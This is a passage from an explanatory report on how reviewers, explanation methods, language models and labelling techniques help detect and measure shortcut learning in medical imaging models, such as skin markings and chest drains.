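Grouping methods and counterfactual images produce candidates, and reviewers decide which are shortcuts. That decision depends on what the cue is, whether it is medically legitimate for the task, and whether the model's use of it matters for patients. It helps to ask these three questions separately, because different people can answer them and because a reviewer who misidentifies the cue will then judge the legitimacy of something the model never used.

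| Reviewer | What is the cue? | Is it legitimate for this task? | Does it matter for patients? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist, such as a dermatologist | Knows signs of disease, may ignore the background | Best placed to judge | Best placed, given figures on the model's errors |
| Technician, such as a radiographer | Knows equipment, positioning and markers | Can explain how local routine produces the cue | Can say how often the cue occurs |
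| Data scientist | Knows image processing and differences between datasets | Needs clinical advice | Can measure the errors but not judge the harm |
| Layperson | Can name everyday objects | Only when no medical knowledge is needed | Can say which errors patients would mind most |
| Language model | Quick first description, sometimes wrong | Can suggest reasons, but knows local practice only if told | Can list possible harms for others to check |

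A hospital that can spare only two reviewers can pair a specialist with a technician, who together will recognise more kinds of cue than two specialists would, or it can use two specialists, who can check each other's judgements of whether a cue is legitimate.

### A marking that records a doctor's suspicion

Dermatologists often mark a lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy. The ink predicts cancer because a doctor has already found the lesion suspicious.

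*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* shows that software can misname this cue. The researchers examined OpenFlamingo, an openly available model that answers questions about images. Their software matched skin photographs against thousands of words and estimated how much each concept raised the model's score for "malignant". The top concepts included "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin). The researchers looked at the photographs that best matched these concepts and saw ink. A reviewer who trusted the term "Purpura/Petechiae" would have asked whether bleeding can be a sign of melanoma, and might not have flagged the cue as a shortcut.

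As with chest drains, whether ink is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. If family doctors use the model to decide which patients to refer, the ink will be missing because no dermatologist has marked those patients' skin yet. In a cancer clinic, the dermatologist's suspicion is arguably evidence worth using, but the model's output would then partly repeat the dermatologist's opinion while appearing to be a second one.

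In other tasks, it is harder to judge whether a candidate is a shortcut. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates melanomas that have spread into deeper skin from those that have not. The researchers kept photographs with surgical markings. They thought the ink was probably less of a problem because every lesion in their data needed removal and none was benign. But they acknowledged that doctors might outline the thicker, more suspicious-looking melanomas, in which case ink would again predict the label. Only someone who knows how the local surgeons work could say whether they mark lesions this way.

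The effect on patients varies too. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a network approved as a medical device in the European market, so the concern extends beyond research models. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* cites earlier work in which markings beside benign moles made a network rate several of them as more suspicious. This significantly lowered its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly clears. For *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study at several hospitals, the researchers told dermatologists to avoid skin markings when photographing lesions. That was sensible for their study, but a clinic that photographs lesions after marking them can't assume it will get the same accuracy.

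With OpenFlamingo, the effect also depended on whether the request included worked examples. The researchers drew purple dots on generated pictures of plain skin and asked for a diagnosis. The dots raised the score for "malignant" on both light and dark skin when the request had no examples, but only on dark skin when it included them. A reviewer who judged the ink harmless after testing one group of patients, or one version of the request, could be wrong about the others.

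### Spotting a cue that nobody has named

In most published demonstrations, the researchers already suspected the cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't suspect the cue.

The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and showed them models that identified dog breeds. Some of the models relied on a planted cue. In half of the conditions, the researchers warned participants about possible planted cues. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model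 for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

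Participants rejected the faulty models only when they had both a warning and concept scores. Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty models from 4 to 3, which may reflect some doubt but is only the middle of the scale. Small differences in the table may not be reliable, since participants who received a warning and saw only predictions rated the faulty models above the sound ones. The concept scores also worked only because someone had included the planted cue among the concepts.

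Adebayo and colleagues also ran separate tests without participants, which help to explain the poor results. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag, depending on the task and the type of map, but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. Concept scores were also poor at detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested specifically for it.

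The maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers added the tag to images and gave them to sound models, which ignored it, the similarity was still 0.41 to 0.81. A reviewer would often have seen the tag highlighted and wrongly concluded that the model used it. *Feature salience* (2026), which tested explanations with watermarks and changes in lightness, likewise concludes that explanations reflect how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

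*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this pessimism, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues. But it scores the explanations themselves, and a person can miss a cue even when the explanation contains enough information to reveal it.

### Forming a correct hypothesis from a group of images

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied the step after grouping, when a person looks at a set of images and says what they have in common. Describing where a model fails is a broader task than finding a shortcut, but the reviewer does much the same work.

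The researchers took a model that recognises objects in photographs and ran two grouping algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on images of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They also made comparison groups by sampling the model's errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 images, described the kind of picture on which the model seemed to fail, and selected the images that matched their description.

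The researchers checked a description by collecting new images that fitted it and measuring the model's accuracy on them. They counted it as correct if that accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
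| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors chosen at random | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The two algorithms produced groups that looked equally coherent, but one led to many more correct descriptions. The number of matching images in a group barely predicted whether its description was correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images matched, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as the average.

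Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model recognises trains in snow as well as it recognises any others. An algorithm could still group the few snowy pictures the model got wrong, and a reviewer would find the group convincing and conclude that snow caused the errors. To rule this out, the reviewer also needs to see the snowy pictures the model got right.

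Participants also often described the same group differently. Three participants examined each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. For 30%, all three disagreed. With one reviewer per group, the description an audit recorded would often have depended on who the reviewer was. The participants were students looking at everyday objects, so these percentages may not carry over to radiologists, but they are still a reason to test a reviewer's description before treating it as a finding.

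### Radiologists, data scientists and clinicians

In *Dataset Examination by Radiologists Reduces Learning Shortcut Bias by AI*, Sarkar, Bajwa and Saraon (2024) examined whether medical training helps by comparing radiologists with data scientists on X-ray collections from early COVID-19 studies. They first used attribution maps to find collections in which models relied on cues outside the lungs. The two groups then independently looked for possible confounders in samples of the COVID-19 and comparison images, without being told the answer.

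The radiologists identified shortcuts more often than the data scientists did (p = 0.039), perhaps because they could recognise cues that a data scientist might miss. In some images, for example, bone development differed in ways that would tell a radiologist that some patients were younger than others. These results are preliminary, and the conference abstract reporting them doesn't include the detection rates or the number of reviewers. Every collection contained a shortcut, so the comparison can't show whether radiologists also raise more false alarms.

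Medical training offered much less protection in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They read patient descriptions that included chest X-rays and judged whether each patient's acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions, according to Miliard in *JAMA research*.

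One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another favoured a diagnosis of heart failure in overweight patients. About half of the clinicians also saw attribution maps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density or body fat. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results.

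| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with maps | 63.9% |

The maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost to the biased predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. They were treating imaginary patients, nobody had asked them to audit the model, and two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Reviewers who know they are looking for a fault might do better. Still, a hospital can't count on its doctors to notice a shortcut during ordinary work just because the software displays a map.

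Newer studies give little reason to expect more from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding attribution maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveys models that explain a prediction by pointing to typical examples, and found only one study that tested such explanations on clinicians. The ten clinicians in that study, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound, became more confident with the explanations, but some became less accurate. Clinicians in these two studies were not asked to find a shortcut, so there is still little direct evidence on expert auditors.

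### Guarding against the common mistakes

Reviewers who expect a pattern will often find one. In Johnson and colleagues' random groups, participants matched nearly nine of the 20 images to a single description, although the instructions encouraged them to describe as many images as possible. An auditor can measure this tendency by mixing in decoys, which are randomly chosen groups with the same share of errors as the real ones. Suppose a reviewer reports a suspicious pattern in 15 of 30 real groups and 4 of 10 decoys. The 50% rate for real groups is much weaker evidence when the rate for decoys is 40%. Reviewers also need the option to answer "no clear pattern" instead of having to describe every group.

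With decoys, a description still needs to be tested on new cases. Random errors may share a real weakness, which is probably why 35% of the descriptions of random groups were correct.

Captions cause a different problem, because a fluent description can persuade a reviewer to see what it describes. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanomas from moles with the help of a model that was right about 10 of every 12 images. When the model was wrong, showing its prediction lowered participants' accuracy by 14.6 percentage points. Adding a written explanation from a language model increased the loss to 21.1 points. Wrong predictions barely affected 153 primary care doctors who performed a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise,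 and medical students did rely more on the AI. But without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

One precaution is to have reviewers describe the images in their own words before they see a caption. Xu and colleagues' results give this some support. Showing the AI's answer first increased the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right, by 19 percentage points in the group with language-model explanations. But the order made no clear difference to final accuracy. Describing the images first takes little effort and leaves a record of what the reviewer saw before reading the caption.

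To remove other hints, reviewers shouldn't be told which groups are decoys, which cue the software flagged or, where possible, what the model predicted, as in the dermatologists' review of counterfactual pairs. But they need to know the model's task to judge whether a cue is legitimate, so it makes sense to collect their descriptions first and then reveal the task and the model's behaviour.

None of these precautions reveal cues that people cannot see. Two independent reviewers may notice more than one reviewer would, but neither will notice a blur too faint to see. An auditor can estimate how much reviewers miss by including a few groups with a planted cue. If a group looks ordinary but the model treats it unusually, the auditor should record "no visible explanation" rather than "no shortcut", because the model may be using a cue the reviewers cannot see. The candidate should then stay open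 for a software test.

### Measuring agreement between two reviewers

Having two people review each candidate independently also shows how much a verdict depends on the reviewer. Percentage agreement is a poor measure of this because two reviewers who call nearly everything legitimate will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. In the invented example below, two dermatologists independently judge 100 candidates.

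| | B says shortcut | B says legitimate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A says shortcut | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A says legitimate | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 candidates, so the observed agreement is 0.85. If each had kept the same overall rates but assigned the verdicts at random, both would have said "shortcut" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and "legitimate" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.60. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the reviewers covered:

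kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

With 100 candidates, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.80, and a shorter list would make it wider.

Kappa can be much lower for the same percentage agreement when shortcuts are rare. Suppose reviewer A flags 10 of 100 candidates as shortcuts and reviewer B flags 9, with only 2 in common. They agree on 85 candidates, because neither flags 83 and both flag 2. But the agreement expected by chance is 0.828, so kappa is only about 0.13. Of the 17 candidates that at least one reviewer flags, they agree on only 2.

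When kappa is low, auditors should check which question caused the disagreement. If the reviewers saw different cues, better example images may help. If they saw the same ink but disagreed about its legitimacy, they may have different clinics in mind, and averaging their verdicts would hide that. Even specialists often disagree on such judgements. Three dermatologists scored the explanations in Xu and colleagues' study, and their kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.42 for whether an explanation was correct and 0.37 for whether it was informative. A high kappa doesn't guarantee that the reviewers are right, since two people with the same training can overlook the same things.

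### Letting a language model judge first

Language models could do much of this work in place of experts. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) argues that human labelling of irrelevant cues is expensive and subjective, and that people often flag attributes that are present only by chance. Its automatic method did as well as human supervision or better when the researchers used each to choose which cues to remove from an image-recognition model. Software also applies the same instructions to every candidate, while a tired reviewer might not.

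*UNMASK* (2026) has a language model make a first judgement of legitimacy. The model reads examples from a text dataset, without their labels, and proposes patterns that recur but are "not logically necessary" for the task. For each pattern, it gives a description, a reason and short code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The code is a useful safeguard because it applies the same definition to every text and lets a reviewer see what the description means in practice.

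The evidence is best for simple questions about what an image or recording contains. *SpurLens* (2025) uses language models to propose cues and an object detector to find them, and human annotators largely agreed with the detector's results. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared an image-reading model's answers about generated pictures with those of human annotators. In four of five experiments, the model's answers matched a given annotator's about as often as two annotators' answers matched each other. But in a set of 85 pictures, the model marked a reflection as having disappeared in 16, while the annotator did so in 44. An auditor should therefore check a model's answers separately for each kind of question.

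Judging whether a feature is legitimate is harder to automate. The criterion "not logically necessary" may work for many text tasks, but few medical signs are logically necessary for a diagnosis. A patient's age and brown spots on the skin around a mole are not, yet both may be reasonable evidence. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead compares a melanoma model's internal features with a list that people prepared in advance. The list classes signs from dermatologists' guidelines as valid, and hair, plasters, rulers, red skin and skin markings as spurious. The comparison quickly revealed that the model used red skin and blue plasters as evidence against melanoma. The list would need revision for a model that diagnoses rashes, because red skin can be a symptom of a rash.

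Whether a feature is a shortcut can depend on local practice, even when the task stays the same. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. In a hospital where families call a priest when they expect the patient to die, the visit reflects the family's judgement. In a hospital where a chaplain visits everyone, the visit is almost no evidence of imminent death, and the model could raise false alarms throughout the ward. A language model can explain this difference if asked, but staff would have to tell it which practice their hospital follows.

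Having several language models vote wouldn't solve this, and they may not agree on what the image shows. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, describe a test in which five models interpreted the same head scan and then graded one another's answers. One grader thought the scan showed a recent stroke and another an old one. A single scan can't show how often this happens, and newer versions have since replaced several of the models. Still, the disagreement suggests that auditors should check a panel of models against human verdicts before relying on its consensus.

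A more cautious approach leaves the final judgement to people. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use several models to caption the sounds behind a classifier's decisions and another to summarise the sounds that recur. People then decide which of these are shortcuts. The summary showed, for example, that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause. In a hospital, this approach would work best if reviewers wrote their own descriptions before reading the summary, and if the technician who records the data had already written down when and why each marking, ruler or wire appears.

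## Extending a few expert labels and measuring the model's reliance

Reviewers usually judge a candidate shortcut from a few dozen images at most, but the dataset may contain thousands more with the same cue. The auditor needs to find them to compare the model's errors with and without the cue. Finding them rarely requires the expert who made the judgement. Once a dermatologist has decided that sticking plasters should not influence a melanoma model, almost anyone can pick out the images that contain one, and software can reduce the number of images that person must check. Even complete labels show only which images contain the cue, so the auditor must then test whether the model relies on it.

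### Ranking a dataset from a few confirmed examples

Pahde and colleagues use the audited model's own representation to find more images like the confirmed ones, which might come from an outlying group in a method such as SpRAy. The procedure is a loop:

1. Software fits a concept direction, h. It trains a simple classifier to separate the representations of images labelled as containing the cue from those of the other images. The direction h is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets.
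2. The software scores every image that lacks the label by projecting the image's representation onto h.
3. A person looks at the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels.
4. The software refits h to the corrected labels, and the loop repeats until the labels stop changing.

The score of an image x is

s = hᵀa(x)

where a(x) is the image's representation in one layer of the network. The formula multiplies each number in the representation by the corresponding number in h and adds the results. Suppose a representation has only three numbers and h is (0.9, 0.1, −0.4). An image with the representation (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) scores 1.8 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.7. An image with the representation (0.2, 1.5, 1.0) scores 0.18 + 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.07, so it would appear much lower in the ranking. As when they grouped cases, the researchers keep only each channel's highest value, so the position of the cue hardly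 matters.

The first direction is rough because some images that the classifier treats as ruler-free contain rulers nobody has labelled yet. These images tend to score highly, so it is worth having a person check the top of the ranking.

Pahde and colleagues tested the ranking on two network designs, using six cues that included rulers, plasters, pacemakers and extra brightness. On images they had not used for fitting, concept directions generally ranked the affected images higher than the best single neuron did. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. For example, only directions from layers near the output could pick out pacemakers. No layer is guaranteed to separate a given cue cleanly, so an auditor should compare several on held-out labelled images.

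The rankings also exposed errors in existing labels. The researchers found rulers in images ranked near the 99th percentile of those labelled as having no ruler, and they found unlabelled pacemakers the same way. These few examples from the top of the ranking don't show how many labels were wrong overall, but anyone calculating subgroup error rates from the original labels would have put these images in the wrong subgroup.

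This experiment tests only the ranking, not the whole loop. The researchers fitted the directions to datasets that already had labels for the cue, so an auditor who starts with 20 or 30 examples may get worse results. The loop can also reinforce a narrow set of first examples. If they all show blue plasters, white ones may never rank high enough for anyone to see. Checking some random low-scoring images in each round would help catch this.

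A direction can also represent something besides the cue. Pahde and colleagues warn that a network may represent colour patterns that indicate melanoma together with natural variation in skin tone. Similarly, if every confirmed example of a chest drain also shows a collapsed lung, the direction may partly represent the collapse. Including patients who have a drain but no collapse makes this less likely.

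A second way to fit the direction is to subtract the average representation of images without the cue from the average of those with it. The researchers recommend the classifier for finding images and the difference in averages for repairing a model. The classifier predicts the cue's presence better, but its weights may also cancel out unrelated patterns, so its direction represents the cue less accurately. They also describe a version that scores images by relevance instead of activation. Relevance depends on the diagnosis the model is predicting, so this version can treat redness as a shortcut for one diagnosis and a valid sign for another.

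### One statement per diagnosis

Experts can also write down what matters for each diagnosis and have software apply those criteria to individual images. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues do this in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images.

The software first draws an attribution map for an image and keeps only the parts that raised the score of the correct class. It groups these into regions, seven in the medical experiments. The vision-language model receives the image, the regions, the correct diagnosis and the expert's description of that diagnosis. It identifies what each region contains and whether the region is relevant. A second request turns its answer into a yes or no for each region. The method then retrains the audited model with a penalty for depending on the irrelevant regions, although an auditor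 could stop before retraining.

They tested the method on knee X-rays with planted "L" and "R" markers, like those Kuhn and colleagues used. The table shows results for three vision-language models. A verdict counted as accurate if a region flagged as irrelevant contained part of a marker.

| Vision-language model | Accurate verdicts | Gain in worst-group accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
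| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The quality of the verdicts depends heavily on the model, and newer models are now available. But the measure covers only the regions the model flagged, so it doesn't show how many markers the model missed.

The verdicts also can't always replace labels for a particular cue. On skin images, GPT-4o flagged everything outside the lesion, including bare skin with no plaster. That works for retraining, but an auditor can't use these flags to identify which images contain plasters. Treating everything outside the lesion as irrelevant would also rule out brown spots on the surrounding skin, which may be a legitimate sign of melanoma. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that relevant and irrelevant features may overlap in an image, and that experts can't always describe what they have learned to see.

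Eighteen people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical images agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant regions 88% of the time. No doctor had to mark individual images. For the knee task, an expert would write two short descriptions instead of marking regions on 256 X-rays.

Koebler and colleagues used the model's confidence to choose those 256 X-rays. They reasoned that networks learn shortcuts more easily than real signs of disease, so a model should be most confident when a shortcut is present. Markers appeared in 56% of the images about which the model was most confident, 25% of randomly chosen images, and 2% of the images about which it was least confident. An auditor looking for more examples of a suspected cue could therefore start with the model's most confident predictions, although a weaker shortcut might produce a smaller difference.

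### Suppressing a shortcut with 50 labelled images

A small set of labels can be enough to find the features inside the model that respond to a cue. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder (the kind of network Mu and Chen used on clinical notes) on the model's representations of the training images. They then use the labelled images to calculate how strongly each of the autoencoder's features correlates with the cue. They set the 1% of features that correlate most strongly to zero, convert the result back into the model's original representation and run the unchanged final layer on it to get a new prediction.

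The version with the fewest labels used 25 benign lesions with a plaster and 25 without. It needed no labelled melanomas, which helps because melanomas with plasters were the rare group in the training data. The table gives the results for skin images and for photographs of land and water birds, where the background is the shortcut.

| Images and network | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
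| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 71.6% | 82.1% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 90.3% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 66.8% | 69.2% |

AlexNet, a much older design, improved less on the skin images. On the birds, it did better with two established methods that used 100 labels, which raised its worst-group accuracy to 58.4% and 53.1%. But on the skin images with ResNet50, the same two methods left worst-group accuracy lower than before any repair.

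Fifty labels were enough to find the features but not to measure the improvement, so Ahsan and colleagues used another 400 labelled images, 100 from each group. Even with 100 images, a measured accuracy of 74% is compatible with a true value from about 65% to 82%.

The experiment also tests whether the model relies on plasters. If suppressing the features associated with plasters makes the model recognise many more melanomas beside plasters, the model was probably using the plasters. An auditor could strengthen this evidence by suppressing the same number of randomly chosen features for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches of X-rays to check their result on film markers.

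### Drain labels from people without medical training

Non-experts can label some shortcuts, such as chest drains. A drain is a visible tube, so labelling it is easier than diagnosing a collapsed lung. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) had two data science students learn from medical articles what drains look like. The students labelled X-rays independently, discussed their disagreements and discarded any image they still disagreed on. They continued until they had 300 X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a drain.

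*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) did the same on a larger scale. Two of the researchers, neither with a medical background, examined 3,709 X-rays and recorded how certain they were about each. They were both certain about 3,543, which they released as part of the NEATX dataset. They also labelled four kinds of tube in 1,011 X-rays from a Spanish collection that already had labels taken from radiology reports. Agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91 for breathing tubes inserted through the neck, 0.72 for chest drains, and moderate for tubes inserted through the nose or mouth. Some of the disagreement may come from the reports, since radiologists don't always mention tubes.

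The researchers then trained a network to detect drains from the non-expert labels. Its AUC was 0.92 on other non-expert labels, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets of labels from a radiologist. This is good evidence that non-experts can supply labels for training a detector. However, the two non-expert labellers had studied the task carefully, and paid crowd workers might do worse. Cheplygina and colleagues also warn against relying on such labels to evaluate models, which is what an auditor needs them for. A sensible compromise is to let non-experts and software label all the images and have a radiologist check a sample from each subgroup.

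The same study suggests that an auditor who can pay for only a few hundred expert labels may gain more by checking diagnoses than by checking drains. For one large collection of X-rays, the researchers compared the original disease labels, which software had extracted from reports, with labels from experts who had looked at the images. They found almost no agreement about pneumonia, partly because doctors need more than an X-ray to diagnose it.

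### Comparing patients with and without drains

An auditor with drain labels can compare the model's performance in different subgroups. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained models to detect collapsed lungs on 24,000 X-rays from one American collection. They built three test sets, each with 300 collapsed lungs and the same number of X-rays showing neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The sets differed only in how many of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The table gives the average AUC of three models on images from the training collection and from another American one.

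| Collapsed lungs with a drain | Same collection | Other collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The models did better when drains were present, as Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro had found with a different model. Larger training sets did not close the gap between the first and last rows. On the same collection, the gap was 0.104 with 4,000 training images and still 0.080 with 24,000. On the other collection, it barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.156.

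Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the models use drains as a shortcut. The results fit this explanation, but undrained collapses also tend to be smaller, which could by itself produce similar results.

The fairest comparison is between patients with and without a drain who don't have a collapsed lung, because the size of the collapse can't affect the result. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because none of their patients without a collapse had a drain. In the invented example of 1,000 X-rays at the start of the audit, the model wrongly detected a collapsed lung in 10 of the 50 patients with a drain but no collapse (20%), and in 52 of the 750 with neither (7%). This is better evidence of a shortcut, but it isn't conclusive, because patients with drains are usually sicker and some may have traces of air around the lung that the reference label doesn't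 record.

### How a coding agent nearly halved reliance on drains

A more recent study, *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Hauke and colleagues, 2026), includes these patients and compares two models on the same test data. In its system, a clinician describes a task in ordinary language and a coding agent develops the model. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. The clinician asked for a model that detects collapsed lungs and warned the agent about drains.

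The X-rays had no drain labels, so the researchers trained a drain detector on the NEATX labels and applied it to every image. It flagged a drain in 59.9% of the training patients with a collapsed lung and 10.2% of those without. A model that relied only on drains would have had an AUC of 0.746 on the test set.

The agent then improved the collapsed-lung detector through up to 30 rounds of changes. It balanced the training batches so that drains were no longer more common among patients with a collapsed lung. It also added a second output to predict whether a drain was present, and trained the rest of the network to make that prediction harder, a technique called gradient reversal. It blended pairs of training images and softened the labels to make the model less overconfident. The table compares the result with a model trained without any attempt to reduce reliance on drains.

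| Measure on the test set | Ordinary model | Agent's final model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median predicted probability of a collapsed lung for patients with a drain but no collapse | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Share of false alarms in patients with a drain | 60% | 31% |
| Correlation between the model's output and the drain detector's output | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| The same correlation after accounting for the diagnosis | 0.48 | 0.26 |

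The last row is the most informative. Drains and collapsed lungs occur together, so even a perfect model's output would correlate with drains. To remove this effect, the researchers calculated a partial correlation, as OSCAR does:

partial correlation = correlation(p − p̄_y, d − d̄_y)

Here p is the model's predicted probability of a collapsed lung and d is the detector's probability of a drain. The terms p̄_y and d̄_y are the averages of p and d among patients with diagnosis y. The result shows whether patients with a drain get higher scores than others with the same diagnosis. It fell by nearly half, to 0.26. Some of what remains may reflect the size of the collapse, which the diagnosis doesn't capture.

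The share of false alarms that occur in patients with drains is easier to misread, because it can fall when a model raises more false alarms in other patients. Suppose an ordinary model raised 100 false alarms, 60 of them in patients with drains. If a new model raised 194, with the same 60 in patients with drains, the share would fall from 60% to 31% without helping any of those patients. The lower median probability and partial correlation make this unlikely to be the whole explanation here, but an auditor should report the false-alarm rate among patients with drains as well as the share.

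All four measures depend on the drain detector. On its own test set, it wrongly flagged about 5% of X-rays without a drain. If it made errors at the same rate among the patients without a collapsed lung, nearly half of the patients it flagged in that group would not have had a drain. Such errors usually make reliance look weaker than it is, but they could make it look stronger if both networks mistook the same wires for drains. Zhao and colleagues note that errors in the predicted labels may affect their results slightly, but the effect could be larger. A radiologist could find out by checking the flagged X-rays from patients without a collapsed lung, since there are few of these compared with the whole test set.

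The study also depended on the clinician knowing about drains. As Zhao and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent could find an unknown shortcut by itself.

### Adding or removing the cue

Subgroup comparisons always leave some doubt because the patients differ in other ways. A paired test avoids this by giving the model two versions of the same image, one with the cue and one without. Suppose an auditor adds a drain to 200 X-rays that show neither a drain nor a collapsed lung. The model raises a false alarm for 12 of the originals and 40 of the altered versions, with 30 answers changing from negative to positive and two changing the other way. Adding the drain raised the false-alarm rate by 14 percentage points, and differences between patients can't explain the increase.

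The alteration itself might change the model's answers, since a pasted drain may have unnatural edges. The auditor can check for this by adding an object of the same size and brightness that is unrelated to the diagnosis. If that changes only three or four answers, the drain probably caused most of the effect. More elaborate editing isn't necessarily safer, since RoentMod also enlarged the heart in some of the X-rays it edited.

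Concept directions can help auditors prepare these tests. Pahde and colleagues trace an image's score s back to its pixels to outline the cue, which an auditor can then cut out and paste into other images. The outline shows what the network responds to, which may be only part of the object. The networks responded mainly to the border of the black circle left by a microscope, so the outline missed most of the dark area. Extra brightness has no outline, but an auditor can brighten or darken the whole image.

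Real pairs are better still, where they exist. A clinic can photograph a mole before and after a dermatologist marks it. X-rays taken before and after a drain is inserted are a poor pair, because the drain is meant to re-expand the lung. X-rays taken just before and just after the drain is removed would be more useful, since the lung should look much the same in both.

### Training versions that know more or less about the cue

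Some attributes, such as age, sex or race, can't be pasted into an image or removed from it. Finding that a model encodes them doesn't show that it uses them. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) includes more than 20 detectors, most of which look for traces of an attribute in the model's representation. In tests on artificial data with no shortcut, three of them gave a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree removed the false alarms, but agreement between detectors of this kind is still mostly evidence that the model encodes the attribute, not that it uses it.

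Shortcut testing, the method of Brown and colleagues, addresses this by varying how strongly the model encodes an attribute such as age. In their main example, they trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs and, through a second output, to predict the patient's age. A setting controlled the influence of the second output. Positive values pushed the network to represent age more strongly, and negative values pushed it to represent age less strongly through gradient reversal, the technique that Zhao and colleagues' agent used for drains. Brown's team trained the model five times at each of 25 values, which gave them 125 versions.

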